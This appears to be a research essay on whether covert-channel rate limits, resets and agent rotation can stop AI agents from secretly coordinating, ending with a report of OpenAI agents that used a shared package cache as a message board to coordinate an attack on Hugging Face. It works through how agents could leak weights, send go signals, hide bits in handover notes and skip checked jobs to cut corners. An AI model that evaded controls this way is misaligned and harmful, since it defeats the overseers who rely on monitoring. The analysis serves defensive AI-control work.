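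Anthropic put a version of the idea into practice in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. The company called these controls more unusual and experimental than the rest of its security programme. It expected the limits to become low enough, over time, that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

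Greenblatt's limit on *total* uploads would prevent the theft, because the whole file would exceed it. Anthropic's limit on the *rate* only slows the theft, so stopping it depends on detection. Suppose defenders have a 20 per cent chance each day of noticing a theft. A thief who needs 11.6 days escapes notice about 8 per cent of the time. If the defenders cut the rate to a tenth, the theft takes 116 days and the thief has practically no chance. But an agent that sends a one-bit signal over an hour escapes notice 99 per cent of the time, and if the same cut stretches the signal to ten hours, it still succeeds 91 per cent of the time.

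Restarting agents gives no extra protection against this kind of theft if the thief collects the data outside the system, since the pieces already received stay there. The theft ends only when someone detects it, the upload limit runs out or the weights lose their value. The thief can also shrink the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed far more than people had assumed, so a theft expected to take months might take days.

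Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a design in which the most capable model sends only yes-or-no answers to a smaller model, which writes the text that users see. If the capable model sends ten bits per question, it has to answer 800 billion questions to leak a terabyte of weights. This would protect the weights very well, but any one of those answers could also be a go signal.

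### The bits that came earlier

Those who claim that rate limits prevent coordination can reply that a one-bit signal works only if both agents already have the plan, which they must have received earlier through training or shared instructions. On this accounting, the scheme needs more than one bit in total, but only the last bit has to use the covert channel.

The accounting is correct, but it doesn't help an operator who can only limit the covert channel. The agents got the earlier bits through routes the operator provided on purpose, such as the training data and the project brief, and nobody counted them. A reset doesn't erase what training put into the weights.

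Two copies of a model that face the same situation may also each work out the same plan without anyone having written it down, much as the stronger model in the ten-bit experiments could work out the small model's questions. But this agreement is fragile. Rinberg and colleagues point out that their method depends on both sides producing identical outputs, and that models in normal use are not strictly deterministic. Small numerical differences can lead two copies to different outputs. Agents that rely on reasoning alike would therefore need either plans so obvious that slightly different reasoning still leads to them, or extra bits to check that they agree.

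Training and shared instructions can supply only what was known when the agents were trained or instructed. Anything else the receiver needs that is new, random and visible only to the sender still has to cross the channel in full. An operator can therefore increase the number of bits a scheme needs as well as reduce the channel's capacity. Suppose a scheme requires one agent to use another's access, and the operator gives every new instance a random 128-bit credential. The sender then has to pass all 128 bits. At one bit per hour, an instance that runs for eight hours can send only eight, and they are worthless afterward because the next instance has a different credential.

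Operators can also impersonate an agent, because a one-bit message has no room for proof of who sent it. If agents treat any blip on a channel as "go", a tester can send a blip and set off the scheme in an environment where it does no harm. Schroeder de Witt warns that such tests stop working once agents can authenticate their messages. This does limit the method, but authentication requires a longer message. For a random signal to pass as genuine less than once in a thousand tries, the agents need about ten bits, which take ten hours to send at one bit per hour, longer than an eight-hour lifetime. The tester does have to know which channel to use, and some plans may start only under conditions that the test doesn't reproduce.

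A slower channel or a shorter lifetime makes little difference if the receiver already has all the access it needs. Suppose a coding agent plants a flaw and a reviewing agent can approve changes by itself. The reviewer needs only a hint that this is the change to let through, and the code it reviews can contain that hint. The operator would do better to stop the reviewer from approving changes alone, for example by also requiring a person's approval or a test that neither agent can alter.

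## Schemes that need continuing communication or an agreed moment to act

An agent that has received a go signal or a stolen key can carry on alone. In other schemes, one agent needs new information from another for as long as the scheme runs. A rate limit can defeat some of these schemes without any resets, because earlier messages don't contain the new information.

### Matching facts that keep changing

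Suppose an operator tosses a coin before each of a worker agent's jobs and checks the job if the coin lands heads. A second agent, which runs the job queue, can see the result. The two agents plan for the worker to cut corners only on unchecked jobs. To know every time whether a job will be checked, the worker needs one bit per job from the second agent.

Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, worked out how much communication such a scheme needs if the match can be imperfect. In their simplest case, nature chooses a series of actions X for one party, which sends a message to a second party, which then chooses its own actions Y. The two can reach a given statistical relationship between X and Y only if the message has a rate of

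R ≥ I(X;Y) bits per decision,

where I(X;Y), the *mutual information*, is the average number of bits that one action reveals about the other. If the worker is equally accurate on heads and tails, the formula for the capacity of the earlier machine-load channel also gives I(X;Y), with p now standing for the share of jobs on which the worker matches the coin.

Matching the coin 90 per cent of the time therefore takes about 0.53 bits per job. A cap of 0.1 bits per job limits agreement to about 68 per cent, even after a million jobs, compared with 50 per cent for blind guessing.

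The agents would need a good code to do even that well. If the queue agent reports every tenth toss and the worker guesses the rest, they agree 55 per cent of the time. If the queue agent knows ten tosses in advance, it can use its one bit to report whether heads or tails is more common among them. The worker then guesses that result all ten times and is right about 62 per cent of the time. Getting close to 68 per cent takes codes that cover very long runs of tosses, and Cuff and colleagues let the sender see the whole series before it writes its message. Agents that learn of each check only shortly beforehand will agree less often than that.

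If the worker does ten jobs an hour, a channel of one bit per hour supplies 0.1 bits per job. If the worker does a job every minute, the channel supplies a sixtieth of a bit per job, and the ceiling drops to about 58 per cent. The same rate limit therefore restricts the agents more when their surroundings change faster.

Cuff and colleagues show that two agents can produce any joint pattern of actions without exchanging messages if they share a source of random numbers, such as a time stamp that each feeds into the same generator. Copies of a model could use this to sabotage the same randomly chosen jobs. But when outside events determine one agent's actions, the other agent's actions will be independent of the first's unless a message passes. For example, if only one copy has seen a check, it can't help the other avoid it without sending a message. Shared random numbers don't reduce the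 communication rate needed in such cases.

A similar limit applies to a third agent that receives no messages. It can coordinate with the worker by following a pattern they agreed on in advance, but the more closely the worker follows that pattern, the less the worker can respond to the coin.

### Errors that grow

A wrong guess about one coin toss doesn't make the next guess any worse. In some processes, though, each error feeds the next, and too slow a channel then leads to complete failure. Control engineers study this with a process whose distance from its target, X, changes at each step according to

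Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ.

Here a is the factor by which the distance grows if nobody intervenes, Z is a random disturbance, and U is the correction made by a controller that learns about X only through the channel. By the *data-rate theorem*, if a is greater than 1, no controller can keep the process within bounds over a channel that carries less than log₂ a bits per step.

If the controller knows only that X lies in an interval, that interval widens by a factor of a at each step. A message of R bits can narrow it to one of 2ᴿ equal parts, so its width changes by a factor of a / 2ᴿ per step. For a process that doubles every hour and a channel of half a bit per hour, the factor is 1.41, and after 20 hours the interval is about a thousand times as wide as it was at the start. Corrections can move the process but can't narrow the interval. A channel of one bit per hour therefore can't steady anything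 that doubles in less than an hour.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, found the smallest number of different messages needed to stabilize a process that grows by a factor of *a* per step, when the sender must choose from a fixed set at every step. The minimum is *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus one, so a yes-or-no signal is enough for any process that grows by a factor of less than 2 per step. The result still holds if every message arrives late by the same amount, or if the channel loses a small share of the messages.

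In their yes-or-no scheme, most bits indicate which side of the target the process is on, but occasional bits indicate whether it has left the expected range. Which kind comes next depends on earlier bits, so the controller has to remember them. A new instance that took over midway without them couldn't tell which kind the next bit was.

*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a controller using a noisy channel needs a capacity of at least log₂ a, and that its chance of still being wrong about an old bit must also fall fast enough over time. Over many ordinary noisy channels, very large deviations remain fairly common even with the best possible controller.

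Few of the schemes that worry AI developers look like this. A closer match would be two agents keeping separate accounts for one business, where one agent has hidden a payment. Later entries build on earlier ones, so the discrepancy may keep growing unless the second agent learns what to falsify next. Stealing a file or planting a flaw in a program doesn't create a discrepancy that grows when the agents stop communicating.

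The theorem also assumes that the receiver has no other view of the process. If the second bookkeeper can read the first one's accounts, it can see the discrepancy directly and may not need the covert channel. Real accounts, markets and computer systems also don't follow a single linear equation. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that in nonlinear systems, holding a process at one point, keeping it inside a region and stabilizing it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. An operator can therefore use the exact threshold for a linear process as a guide to which schemes a rate limit might stop, but can't derive a safe value of C from it.

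### Information that arrives too late

Deadlines give the prevention claim a simpler argument. If the sender learns a fact at a time D before the receiver has to act on it, a steady channel can deliver at most C × D bits in time, plus any burst that the limit allows. A scheme that needs B bits about that fact fails whenever

C × D < B.

The prevention inequality applies here with a deadline in place of a lifetime. The operator doesn't have to erase anything, because a file written before anyone knew a fact can't contain it.

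Suppose two agents prepare sealed bids for rival customers, and one tries to send the other its customer's price, which takes ten bits because the price could be any of 1,024 equally likely amounts. If the customer sets the price two hours before bidding closes, a channel of one bit per hour delivers only two bits, which narrows the price to 256 possibilities and may still help the rival a little. If the customer sets it a day ahead, all ten bits arrive with 14 hours to spare.

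An operator can therefore shorten the notice as well as slow the channel, and shortening the notice is sometimes much easier. In the coin-toss example, the operator could toss the coin after the worker has finished the job. The queue agent would then have nothing useful to send, whatever the channel's capacity.

### Agreeing on when to act

Other schemes need very little information but fail badly if one agent acts alone. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses to study what groups of computers can know. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

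General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack until B confirms it. B sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether A received it, and so on. No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack whether it arrives or not. The generals could then do without that message. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so they could do without any messages at all. But if no messages arrive, neither general attacks, so no such plan exists.

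The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that unreliable messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so without them. They also show that even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no plan can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too.

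This result holds at any capacity, but it rules out only a guaranteed joint attack. A channel that carries a million bits per second but might lose any message can't provide that guarantee. Halpern and Moses point out that, with suitable assumptions about delivery, the generals can still arrange that if one attacks, the other very probably will too.

### When one message is enough

Generals who each look after their own troops may find an attack too risky even when the other general will probably join it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that such players may fail to coordinate even when many messages have got through. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells the game with the two generals. A joint attack on an unprepared enemy is worth 1 to each general, staying in camp is worth 0, and taking part in a failed attack is worth −M,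 where M is much more than 1. Only General A learns whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, A sends a message, B confirms it, A confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost.

Suppose the enemy is prepared one time in ten and each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. If B hears nothing, the probability that the enemy is prepared is about 92 per cent, so B stays in camp. If A has sent a message and heard nothing back, either the message or its confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.25 per cent, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. A therefore thinks B probably knows nothing and will stay in camp, so A stays too. B can foresee this and won't attack after one message, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Neither general ever attacks, even after a hundred messages have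 arrived.

Morris and Shin regard the endless confirmations as a foolish way to communicate. If A sends one message and B doesn't reply, both generals have reason to follow a plan in which A attacks after sending and B attacks on receiving. A is 99 per cent sure that the message arrived, which is enough to justify attacking if M is below 99. So the generals do better with fewer messages, and two agents may be able to coordinate even if an operator leaves them room for only one reliable message.

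*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a weaker kind of common knowledge that distinguishes the two arrangements. For a given probability p, such as 99 per cent, a fact is *common p-belief* if each player is at least p sure of it, at least p sure that all the others are too, and so on without end. When the single message arrives, the enemy's weakness becomes common 99-per-cent-belief. With the chain of confirmations, it never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

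If a game has finitely many players and choices, some plans that work under common knowledge also work under common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1. These are the plans where any player who departs alone ends up strictly worse off. For the generals, p must be at least M / (M + 1).

On a noisy channel, agents can often reach that level by waiting. The table applies the generals' condition to the machine-load channel from earlier, where one agent repeats a single bit and the other accepts the majority value of its readings. It assumes that "go" and "don't go" were equally likely beforehand.

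| Loss from a failed attack, if success is worth 1 | Confidence needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | about 1¼ hours |
| 100 | 99.0% | about 3¾ hours |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | about 6⅔ hours |

All three fit within an eight-hour lifetime. The times would be longer if "go" were rare, since the receiver would then need stronger evidence to rule out a false alarm.

Copies of one model may not need even this much confidence. In Morris and Shin's analysis, the endless confirmations prevent an attack only because each general would rather have the other attack alone and neither can commit to a plan beforehand. If both generals lose M whenever only one attacks, the confidence they need drops to M / (2M + 1), which is less than one half. Some plan that includes a joint attack is then possible under any messaging arrangement, provided the enemy is rarely prepared. If the generals reliably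 follow a rule fixed in advance, a single message that usually arrives is enough even when their interests differ.

Two instances with the same weights may well have similar aims and follow the same rule, so the electronic mail game is weak evidence that an unreliable channel would stop them. It is stronger evidence for agents from different companies that have reasons to leave the risk to each other. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails with more realistic message timing and with more players, so the result isn't limited to two generals who take turns writing to each other.

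### Late messages and lost messages

The impossibility result for the generals depends on uncertainty about delivery, which a rate limit doesn't necessarily create. Halpern and Moses show that if every message takes exactly an hour, the fact that A sent a message becomes common knowledge an hour later. A shared clock has the same effect if messages always arrive within a known time and state when they were sent.

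*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) goes further with an example in which nobody has an accurate clock. Around noon, one general learns that conditions will suit an attack at sundown and sends an emissary to the other, who is sure to receive him within one to two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare. The first starts preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when the emissary arrives, so both are ready by sundown.

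If a rate limiter queues messages but eventually delivers them all, it only postpones the plan. At one bit per hour, agents that need ten bits can send them over ten hours and act together at hour 12. If the delay has no upper limit, the generals again have no guarantee of attacking together, just as when messages can be lost. But agents that accept a high probability of success can still wait until their messages are unlikely to be undelivered.

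Delays of uncertain length are more of an obstacle if the agents have no shared clock and each wants to avoid acting first. Morris and Shin consider two generals, A and B, where A's message to B takes either no time or a short time ε, with equal probability. A would lose more by attacking alone for a moment than it would gain by attacking jointly for the same moment, so A waits until B has certainly begun. A's wait after sending the message must therefore be ε longer than B's planned wait after receiving it. B reasons in the same way and waits as long after receiving the message as A plans to wait after sending it. Both conditions can't hold at once, so neither general ever attacks. If the generals are willing to follow a rule that A attacks on sending the message and B attacks on receiving it, A fights alone for at most ε.

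AI agents can often read the time from a system clock or from the dates on files and log entries, so random delays alone are unlikely to stop them from choosing a common moment to act. Dropping messages at random or adding noise hinders them more, because they must then repeat messages to be confident. Without a deadline, this repetition only delays them. With a deadline, noise can prevent a joint action if time runs out before the agents are confident enough to act. This would happen over the machine-load channel if they had one hour and a failed attempt were ten times as bad for them as a success was good.

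### Redesigning the scheme

All these limits apply to a particular scheme, and capable agents could choose a different one. The worker trying to avoid checks doesn't have to match the coin on every job. It could behave well by default and cut corners only when it knows a job won't be checked. With 0.1 bits per job, the queue agent can use one bit to tell the worker whether each tenth job will be checked, if it learns this early enough for the bit to arrive. Half of those jobs are unchecked, so the worker can cheat on 5 per cent of all jobs without getting caught. By Cuff and colleagues' formula, the best possible code would raise this to about 9 per cent.

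The agents could also choose a goal that takes less information. Suppose nature assigns one of ten tasks to an agent at random. A partner that wants to work on the *same* task needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per assignment. One that only wants to work on a *different* task needs

log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits.

That cuts communication by over 95 per cent, although even a partner choosing at random would avoid the other's task nine times out of ten.

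Agents can also make coordination easier by agreeing to limit their choices. Morris and Shin describe two people who want to meet on a street, ideally at a bar at one end in dry weather and at a restaurant at the other end in wet weather. One can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If they can choose any point on the street, each does best to stand at the average of where the other might be, so each person's dry and wet positions must be only 98 per cent as far apart as the other's. This can hold for both only if the distance is zero, so the only stable arrangement is to ignore the weather and always meet at the same place. But if they agree beforehand to use only the two ends, a 99 per cent chance of finding the other person is enough reason to go to the end where the other is more likely to be.

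A redesigned scheme of this kind responds to less of what is happening. The two people can't adjust their meeting point to small changes in the weather, and the worker passes up most of its chances to cheat. A scheme can also save bits by fixing its moment of action in advance, but then it will go ahead even if conditions have changed.

This loss is enough to defeat some schemes. If the worker must cut corners on most unchecked jobs to gain anything, a cap of 0.1 bits per job prevents it from succeeding, however long the scheme runs. But at ten jobs an hour, a worker that cheats on 5 per cent of them still does four bad jobs in an eight-hour shift, so the cap does not prevent harm that takes only one bad job.

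## What a reset erases and what survives it

Many schemes have no deadline. A stolen password or a set of instructions may be as useful next week as today, so the agents can collect it in pieces over several days. A rate limit can stop such a scheme only if the agents lose the pieces they have before the rest arrive. The claim that rate limits prevent coordination depends on this happening whenever an instance ends. It does happen to anything stored only in the instance's working memory, but agents on long jobs usually save some of their progress elsewhere, because their operators want them to.

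### Where progress can survive

Rotation discards everything in an instance's working memory. The effect of a reset depends on when the operator saved the state it restores. If the saved copy dates from before the agents made contact, nothing of the scheme remains. If it dates from hour 20 of the scheme, every reset brings back whatever the agents had by then.

The operator also has to reset every agent that holds progress. Replacing the sender each night erases nothing that matters if the receiver keeps running, because the receiver still has every bit that earlier senders delivered.

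In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much covert communication can depend on working memory. A receiving agent had to identify which of four secret facts a sending agent knew, so a blind guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. After 60 rounds together, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time. Without its history, the receiver was right in 26 per cent of the same final tests. With the last eight rounds it was right in about 96 per cent, and with the last sixteen it did as well as with all 60. So a complete wipe removed the ability, but software that trims an agent's memory to its most recent exchanges would have left it almost intact.

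But operators rarely want a new instance to start from nothing. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that long-running agents work in separate sessions, each starting with "no memory of what came before". To solve this, Anthropic had one agent set up the project and later ones advance it in stages, each leaving material for the next. An Anthropic developers' guide describes three ways to manage an agent's limited working memory: replacing a long conversation with a summary (*compaction*), clearing old tool results, and letting the agent store notes outside the conversation. Clearing tool results may happen to delete part of a scheme's progress, but summaries and notes are meant to preserve whatever the agent will need later, which could include that progress.

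A reset may be designed to help an agent continue its work. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers added resets to the software around Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its working memory. Such a reset works well if the agent can resume smoothly, but stopping a scheme requires breaking that continuity. Anthropic also warns that the assumptions behind such software go stale as models improve, so engineers could remove resets they no longer need for performance while an operator still relies on them for security.

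A short handover note can carry a scheme forward. At the earlier estimate of three bits per token, a 500-token note has room for 1,500 hidden bits. The operator could replace the note with a form that has ten yes-or-no boxes, which would limit it to ten bits, but ten bits are seldom enough to brief the next instance on a complicated job.

Progress can also survive in a shared store, which is any place that several agents can write to and read from, such as a file system or a cache. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes another example, an unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. The work itself can also carry progress past a reset, because a new coding agent has to read its predecessor's code to continue it, and the predecessor chose much of how that code was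 written.

Computer-security standards treat ending a program and clearing its data as separate tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *non-persistence* control, reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation's *SI-14*, requires organizations to start components in a known state and end them after each session or at regular intervals. For AI agents, this would be rotation. A supplement, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SI-14(2) Non-persistence*, requires organizations to refresh information on a schedule or generate it on demand, and to delete it when they no longer need it.

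According to the official rationale for non-persistence, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a component that runs only for a limited period does not give attackers enough time to exploit its weaknesses. This resembles the prevention claim, but the same passage also includes the assumption that some attacks will succeed given enough time, and the weaker claim that non-persistence makes an attacker's work harder.

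Resets and rotation leave the model's weights unchanged, so each new instance has the same habits and expectations as the one it replaces. Agents normally can't alter their weights while they work, so the weights don't record a scheme's progress. But the weights can still reduce the number of bits a scheme needs, by making a plan obvious to every copy (a lower B) or by leading every copy to expect the same code (a lower S).

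Retraining changes the weights but may leave many of these habits in place. It can also make matters worse if the operator trains the next model on transcripts of agents that were pursuing a scheme, because some of their progress may end up in the weights of every new copy.

| Place | Does a reset clear it? | Does rotation clear it? | Does retraining clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Yes, if the saved state predates the scheme | Yes | Only if the operator also ends the running instances |
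| Notes and summaries for a successor | No | No | No |
| Shared store | No | No | No |
| Weights | No | No | Partly |

### How much a scheme can accumulate

The prevention claim's original inequality, C × L < B, applies when nothing survives. To allow for carry-over, let M be the most that can survive a reset. A new pair of instances then starts with at most M bits. It spends S bits on set-up, which leaves C × L − S bits for the message. By the end of its lifetime it holds at most

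M + (C × L − S) bits.

The next pair again starts with at most M bits, so the total never exceeds this ceiling, however many times the operator replaces the pair. The scheme is certain to fail only if

B > M + (C × L − S).

Suppose a pair of agents has a channel of 1 bit per hour, the operator replaces both instances every 24 hours, and their scheme needs 64 bits. Set-up uses 8 of each day's 24 bits, which leaves 16 for the scheme. The table gives the total at the end of each day for three amounts of carry-over.

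| End of day | M = 0 | M = 32 | M = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 64 |

With no carry-over, the agents lose each day's work and never get past 16 bits. If 32 bits can survive a reset, the agents reach 48 on the third day but keep only 32 overnight, so they never get past 48. If 64 bits can survive, the scheme succeeds on the fourth day. Without resets it would have taken 72 hours, 8 for set-up and 64 for the message, so daily rotation delays it by only one day in this case.

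A 48-bit store would also let the agents finish on the fourth day, because the last pair adds the final 16 bits itself, so they don't need room to store the whole message. With a 47-bit store the total peaks at 63, and the receiver has a 50% chance of guessing the missing bit. The operator therefore has to keep M well below 48. This calculation is for a single pair, and many pairs running at once could fill the same store much faster.

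The example also assumes that the sender's successor can still access the message. If the first sender learned a password from a document that its successor can't open, the undelivered part of the password is lost when the first sender is reset. The successor must also know where to resume, but it may be able to work this out from the date if every pair sends 16 bits a day.

Agents can save time by storing their code as well. This doesn't raise the ceiling, because the code takes up 8 bits of the store, which offsets the 8 bits saved on set-up. But it lets later pairs use all 24 hours for the message. With a 64-bit store, the totals become 16, 40 and 64 bits, and the scheme succeeds on the third day.

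If the agents can't store the code, set-up makes short lifetimes much more effective against the scheme. With 12-hour lifetimes, each pair has only 4 useful bits, so a scheme with a 64-bit store needs 16 lifetimes, or eight days. With 8-hour lifetimes, set-up takes the whole lifetime and the scheme makes no progress. But if new agents need no set-up, a pair with a large enough store finishes in 64 hours however often the operator replaces it. The effect of short lifetimes therefore depends heavily on the size of S.

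### How much set-up new agents need

S includes the number of bits it takes to agree on a code. If 256 codes are equally plausible, choosing one takes 8 bits. Shared expectations can reduce this. If both agents give the same code a 90 per cent probability and consider the other 255 equally likely, identifying the code takes only about 1.3 bits on average. They might also skip the negotiation and try the most likely code.

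Language models can develop shared conventions from little experience. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points for a match and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the group settled on one letter by round 15, counting in rounds of the whole population. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

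This was an open game in which agents saw their partner's choice after every interaction. Agents using a covert channel may get much less feedback, so the number of rounds doesn't convert directly into a value of S. But the experiment shows that a memory of five interactions is enough to sustain a convention.

It also suggests that the timing of resets matters. If the operator replaces agents one at a time, a convention can survive in the memories of the others without being written down. In a two-letter version of the game, an agent that failed to match its partner switched letters the next time in about 97 per cent of cases, so a newcomer would probably adopt the group's existing convention after one or two interactions.

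Clearing every agent's memory at once removes the convention, but the same one may well return. When populations of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 started with empty memories and a choice between Q and M, they agreed on M in all 40 runs with each model, even though individual agents showed no significant preference for either letter on their first move. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less predictable and settled on the favoured letter in 26 of 40 runs.

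Critics argued that these results could not be distinguished from *data leakage*, in which models repeat patterns from training. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that groups developed preferences even when individual agents started without any. The dispute matters to operators because wiping working memory removes a convention that agents learned from each other, but not one they learned in training.

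The Llama results fall in between, since the agents needed to interact to form the convention but their weights made the outcome predictable. A similar tendency appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned into an assistant. The options in that test were random six-character strings, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The result suggests that redoing only the fine-tuning might not remove such tendencies.

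### Whether copies of one model need any set-up

One objection to counting on S is that copies of one model start with the same expectations and so may need no negotiation. Good evidence supports this when the copies only have to make the same choice. When Ashery and colleagues offered Llama 3 agents the whole alphabet, agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose A. Agreeing on one of 26 equally likely letters would take 4.7 bits, but these agents needed hardly any.

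In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds of simple games without communicating, telling them only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 matched a standard game-theory benchmark for players who can't coordinate, and 1 was the best joint outcome. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Copies of these models may need almost no communication to agree on a common choice. Because every copy knew it was playing against its own model, we can't tell from the scores how much that knowledge helped.

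Similarity can be a handicap when copies need to act differently. Sinishaw and colleagues tested models in games that rewarded two players for making different choices. With several of the smaller open models, both copies tended to reason their way to the same answer, and they scored below −0.5, where −1 was the worst possible score.

The naming-game data show a similar effect. Suppose two copies of Llama 3.1 play only with each other and first choose different letters. At the response rates Ashery and colleagues measured, both copies would switch and fail to match again about 95 per cent of the time. If that happens, they have about a 53 per cent chance of matching on the third attempt.

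Larger groups had even more trouble. In teams of two or three agents with three options each, most of the open models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did worse than the benchmark in nearly every kind of game. The researchers didn't test Gemini or GPT-5.6 in the team games because of the cost, so stronger models might do better. An operator may also solve the problem for the agents by giving them different jobs. The roles of worker and reviewer, for example, could determine which agent sends and which receives.

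*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) came closer to testing a covert channel between new instances. One instance had to tell another which of two words was its target, without sharing any memory or making the signal obvious to a casual reader. A pair passed only if it succeeded with each word as the target in turn, which guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 92 per cent of cases. The other six models passed in between 5 and 64 per cent of cases with their own copies, partly because some reached the output limit before finishing. So having the same weights isn't always enough to bring S close to zero, but at least one strong model needed almost no set-up for this task.

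### Whether different models need more

An operator could respond by using different models for agents that must stay apart. In a smaller test by Shirnin and Kudelya, pairs from different model families passed in 40 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for copies of the same model. This is the most direct evidence that mixing models raises S. However, the test used only 30 word pairs, and the researchers chose them all because each model had already succeeded on them with its own copies. This favours the copies, so the true difference may be smaller.

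*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) also found that models from one family agreed much more often than a mixed group when they had to choose the same item from a list without communicating. But the right instruction could make agreement much easier. When one question offered five times of the week, most of the models' answers were split between two of them. When the researchers asked the models to choose as people from Nottingham would, nearly all picked Saturday night, and two randomly selected answers matched about 95 per cent of the time. An operator who gives different models the same detailed brief may therefore supply some of the common ground that their weights lack.

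The evidence conflicts on how different the models are to begin with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the answers and found that they do not form two groups. They also objected to using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline for similarity, because answers to the same question naturally have something in common. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they left open whether the "hivemind" is real.

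For estimating S, it doesn't matter much whether similarity comes from the prompt or from the models. Two agents that answer similarly because they share a prompt can still use that similarity to coordinate. But the operator can change a prompt much more easily than a model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more varied.

Mixing models may also help less as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the two-letter version of the naming game, three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all leaned towards the same letter, which is a small hint of the same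 pattern.

Besides changing the models, an operator can remove cues that help agents agree. Aharon and colleagues found that models often picked the first item on a list because they expected another model to do the same. Showing each agent the list in a different order makes that rule useless. More reasoning didn't help the models find a better rule, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote a long justification before choosing by position anyway.

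In most of these experiments, the researchers told the agents that they had a partner and what goal to pursue. Agents starting an unsanctioned scheme would first have to find a willing partner and a channel that both could use. This step could make S much larger than the tests suggest, or it could add almost nothing if the agents' weights or instructions already lead them to make the same choices.

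An operator who needs a guarantee should therefore assume that S is zero and require

B > M + C × L.

For the example pair replaced every 24 hours, this raises the ceiling from 16 to 24 bits with no carry-over, and from 48 to 56 bits if 32 bits can survive. Both new ceilings are still below the 64 bits the scheme needs. The main consequence is that the store must now hold less than 40 bits of a scheme's progress instead of less than 48. At three bits per token, a handover note that the agent writes freely would reach that limit after about 13 tokens.

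## What the July 2026 Hugging Face incident shows about resets and shared storage

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents kept an unsanctioned project going for days, although resets erased parts of their memory and individual agents came and went. The project led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their findings show what happens when resets erase the agents' memory but not the storage that holds their notes.

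### A message board in a package cache

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer and was not supposed to communicate with the others. But they all installed software through Artifactory, a shared service that fetches and caches software packages.

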